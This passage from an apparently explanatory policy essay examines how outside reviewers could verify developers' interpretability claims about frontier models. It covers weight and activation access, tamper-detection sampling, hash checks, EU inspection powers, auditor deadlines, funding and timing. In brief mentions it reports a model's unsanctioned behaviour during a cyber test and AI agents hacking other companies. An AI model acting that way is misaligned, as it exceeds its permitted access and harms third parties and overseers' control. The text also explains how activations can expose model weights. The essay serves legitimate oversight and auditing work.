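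| Reviewer's code on the developer's machines | staff, perhaps GPU time | code that smuggles data out | that nobody is watching or interfering |
| Developer exports activations | disk and training | leaks of text or model design | that the activations are genuine |
| Developer trains to specification | staff to write and check it | very little | nearly every step |

**Holding the weights** gives the reviewer the most freedom. They can choose any layer and text, repeat every intervention, and keep their tests secret. A model the size of Kimi K2 fits on eight H200s, which together rent for $55 an hour. But a thief could copy its 1 TB of weights over a 10-gigabit connection in 14 minutes, and a reviewer's premises may be insecure. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report about a model's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its cyber tests. In October 2026 it described security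 changes to its evaluations and the work still to be done. The incident didn't involve stolen weights, but a developer could reasonably ask about it before handing over its own.

**Running the reviewer's code on the developer's machines** is probably the best compromise. The weights stay with the developer, and the reviewer can still steer the model and send corrections back through it. A cap on outgoing data would help protect the weights. A dictionary with 1 million features takes up about 30 GB at 2 bytes per number, so a 100 GB cap would let the reviewer take out dictionaries from three random seeds, while hostile code could copy at most a tenth of the weights. The developer could also inspect the code, though that takes time and reveals what the reviewer is looking for. Secret test transcripts are a particular problem because the reviewer can't reuse them if the developer logs them.

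**Exporting activations** lets the reviewer train the dictionary without the developer's involvement. Case A's 43 TB would take about ten hours to send over the same 10-gigabit connection, case B's data five days, and case C's most of a year. The reviewer can look for a feature in this data and compare it with the developer's, but the developer would have to run any interventions needed to test an effect claim.

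**Training to specification** costs the reviewer least, since the developer already has the hardware and working code. It is also the least independent option. A developer could train ten seeds and hand over the one that suited it. The reviewer can prevent this by choosing the seed and the text, and by requiring the developer to save the dictionary at regular intervals. The reviewer then picks some intervals at random and has them rerun under supervision. If the developer tampered with a share a of them, m reruns catch it with probability

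1 − (1 − a)^m

If 5% of the intervals were altered, rerunning 59 of them would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run with 1,000 intervals, that adds about 6% to the training cost. This could be good enough for presence claims, but it is weaker support for absence claims, because there a developer gains from every small fault that makes the dictionary worse.

### Why activations may be sensitive

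Activations carry information about the text a model is reading, so natural language autoencoders can turn them into rough descriptions of that text. Using public text avoids this privacy problem, but if the disputed transcripts came from real users, the activations need the same protection as the conversations.

Activations can also reveal the model's design. A single activation reveals d, which most developers of closed models keep private. More seriously, activations can expose some of the model's weights. A model computes its next-token scores s from its final activation x as s = W x (after a standard rescaling), where W is a table of weights. Anyone who has the scores and final activations for d linearly independent tokens can solve for W exactly. For a model with Kimi K2's shape, that takes 7,168 of the 3 billion tokens in case A.

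The middle layers are harder to copy because they do more than a single multiplication. But someone with a layer's input and output activations could train an imitation of it, which is roughly how transcoders work. Activations from one middle layer are therefore much less sensitive than those from two neighbouring layers, and less sensitive than those from the last layer together with the scores. A reviewer who can name the disputed layer in advance should ask for only that layer's activations.

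Rivals could also use activations to train their own models. The activations in Case A contain about 21 trillion numbers, or 20 for every parameter in Kimi K2. Each token's activations provide far more to imitate than a word of output would, though that doesn't mean anyone could recover the parameters from them. A contract that limits the use of the data and requires its deletion reduces this risk and costs little.

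### Checking that the activations are genuine

A developer could supply activations from the wrong model by mistake as easily as deliberately. Companies keep many snapshots of a model, and Anthropic's own analysis of Claude Mythos 5.1 used an early one. The reviewer has to establish that the activations came from a particular set of weights and that the public uses those weights.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. If the developer publishes a hash of the weights at release, a reviewer who holds the weights or works on site can recompute it and compare, so the developer can't quietly substitute another snapshot once a dispute has started. But many companies serve compressed copies of a model, each with its own hash, so the developer would have to publish several.

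The reviewer can check exported activations by sending someone to the developer's offices to recompute a random sample. If 1% of the texts came with false activations, a random sample of 299 texts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the false ones. Recomputing 299 texts of about 1,000 tokens each takes roughly 20 seconds at the speed Goodfire reached. The results won't match the exported activations exactly, because servers group texts differently on each run, which changes the rounding. The reviewer and developer should agree in advance on how large a difference to accept, perhaps by running some of the texts twice to see how much the results vary.

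This still doesn't connect the weights to the public service. The reviewer can do that by collecting replies through an ordinary customer account and asking how probable each token was under the weights on site, compared with another candidate such as the previous snapshot. If the replies really come from the first set of weights, and D is the average advantage in log-probability per token, then evidence of 1,000 to 1 takes about

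tokens = ln(1,000) / D = 6.9 / D

With D = 0.01, a very slight difference, 690 tokens are enough. With D = 0.0001, the test needs 69,000, which is still cheap. The developer has to disclose any hidden instructions and sampling settings, because these also change the replies. The test only distinguishes between the candidates the reviewer has, so it can show that the public service resembles the June snapshot more than the April one, but it can't rule out a third snapshot that nobody mentioned.

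A developer that wanted to cheat could still serve one model to reviewers' accounts and another to everyone else. Reviewers can make this harder by using several accounts that the developer can't link to them. Reviewers with legal access to the servers could check which model the servers load.

### What outside reviewers have been given

Most of the known outside access has been for testing behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported on voluntary work with the UK and US institutes. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* links this work to an earlier government account of "deep system access". The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that the purpose was to find and fix weaknesses in the models' safeguards. Such access can go well beyond what a customer gets, but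 attacking safeguards doesn't require billions of activations.

The system cards for Anthropic's 2026 models contain a little outside evidence about internals, such as outside researchers' doubts about one of the test-related vectors in the Mythos 5 card. Outsiders can therefore contribute without training a dictionary. Otherwise, Anthropic did the card's measurements of test awareness itself.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, shows what a reviewer can do with confidential documents. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version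 led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So private evidence changed an outsider's judgement, which is a good argument for giving reviewers more of it. This case also shows that a reviewer can be quite critical without retraining anything. But a reviewer can't tell from documents whether a feature would appear in a second dictionary, and has to rely on the developer to have run the right experiments.

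### What the EU's powers do and don't guarantee

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The legal basis is Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

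The European Commission's detailed rules suit a replication well. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides that access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to "inspect and modify the system state", which should cover reading activations and steering with features. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum throughput, so a provider couldn't comply by offering access as slow as 100 tokens per second. It can also order the provider to switch off logging, which would protect secret test transcripts. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

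Nearly all of this is optional for the Commission, though. It doesn't have to open an evaluation, ask for activations or retrain a dictionary. A university group has no right of access unless the Commission appoints it. Appointed experts must keep business secrets confidential, so the public might never see the dictionary or the transcripts. The access has to suit the evaluation's objectives, and a provider could argue that a dispute about one feature doesn't justify copying its weights. The rules also don't require the provider to supply GPUs for training.

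Lawyers also dispute how far the Act applies, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies, the AI Office began looking into both. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. These cases are about security incidents, but they may show how much access the Commission is willing to demand.

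### The auditors due by 31 December

In the US, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord signed in September. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before they have a standard to audit against.

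An auditor could check that a company followed its own procedures without reading any activations. Whether any auditor tests a feature-level claim will depend on the contracts, and the companies are choosing and presumably paying the auditors. ABC News reports that, as of November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the accord. Companies that want the audits to be taken seriously could write access to activations and the right to publish results into the contracts now.

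### Who should pay

The case for developers paying is that they make the claim, profit from the model, and already have the machines and the code. The reviewer's staff costs would also fall if the developer lent a working pipeline for saving activations. Public reviewers also have other uses for their budgets. Developers sometimes support this view themselves. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more funding for the US centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new British biosecurity lab up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury. Credits like these wouldn't directly help a replication, because they buy the model's output and not its activations.

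A reviewer who depends on a developer's money may hesitate to publish bad news. A 20-person evaluator that earned $1 million a year from one company would lose a sixth of its income if that contract ended. Borrowing compute from the developer creates a milder version of the problem, since the developer can withdraw it halfway through or learn from the jobs what the reviewer suspects. Even a reviewer that takes no money may want to stay on good terms with a developer to get the next model early. The UK institute faces this pressure too, because developers give it access voluntarily.

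When the Commission appoints an expert, EU law requires it to consider shared personnel or resources and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a group that accepted a developer's GPUs for one replication might find it harder to get appointed for the next. The most experienced teams are also likely to have the most ties.

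A common fund would avoid much of this. If the six companies each contributed $500,000 a year, the $3 million would cover twelve replications at the top of case A's cost range, or one at the top of case B's. Someone other than the companies would choose the claims and the reviewers, and pay the reviewers whatever they found. Developers would still have to provide access and their engineers' help, but a reviewer's income would no longer depend on pleasing any one of them.

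### Weeks of work and months between models

Anthropic published system cards for Mythos Preview in April 2026, for Mythos 5 in June and for Mythos 5.1 in September, so a reviewer had two or three months before the next model arrived. The computing fits into that time. The people are slower:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations on ten nodes | 6 hours | 3.3 days |
| Dense training on 64 H100s | 2.3 hours | 3 weeks |
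| Staff work for a team of three | 1–3 months | 3–8 months |

A well-prepared team could finish case A before the next release, but a slow start could make it late. Case B would usually come too late. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5's successor in the same month the agency got access. METR's review appeared in late October but covered the level of risk in July. Legal proceedings add further delay, because the Commission has to allow a provider at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine.

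Reviewers can work much faster when they have prepared in advance. The UK AI Security Institute released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. A replication could approach that speed if the contract, the secret transcripts and the code were already in place, leaving only collection, training and the search for the feature. Open models are good enough for the preparation. On cyber tasks, the institute found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

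A late result is still useful if the developer makes the same claim about its next model, but reviewers can produce one only if the developer has kept the snapshot that the original claim was about. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a model the size of Kimi K2 costs about $21 a month, so a developer that promised two years of storage for every snapshot cited in a system card would pay around $500 per snapshot.
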